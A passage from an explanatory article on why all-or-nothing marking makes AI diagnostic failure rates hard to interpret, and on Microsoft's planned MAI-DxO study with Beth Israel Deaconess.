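Nobody can work out the current failure rate from general progress in AI, because all-or-nothing marking makes the rate very sensitive to small improvements in accuracy on each option. In the earlier example of questions with ten options, a model that judges 85% of the options correctly would fail about 80% of the questions. At 95% it would fail about 40%, and at 98% about 18%.

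A model whose accuracy rose from 85% to 95% would make two-thirds fewer mistakes, and its failure rate would halve. A headline writer could then report that chatbot misdiagnosis had halved, which would be as misleading as the original claim.

The failure rate may also stay high even if the models improve, because competent doctors can disagree about which diagnoses belong on a list. Without doctors' scores on the same cases, no one can tell how low the rate could reasonably go. The gap between differential diagnosis and other tasks also hardly changed between the team's 2023 and 2026 studies, so newer models may well still do worst on the differential.

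A rerun would still use written cases and could not produce a misdiagnosis rate. Microsoft's next study, planned with Beth Israel Deaconess, may come closer. According to EconoTimes, patients there will interact with MAI-DxO while researchers compare its assessments with doctors' independent evaluations. Lapid reports that the work will begin with triage in the emergency department's waiting rooms, the early stage that the April headlines were about. Microsoft has not given a start date.
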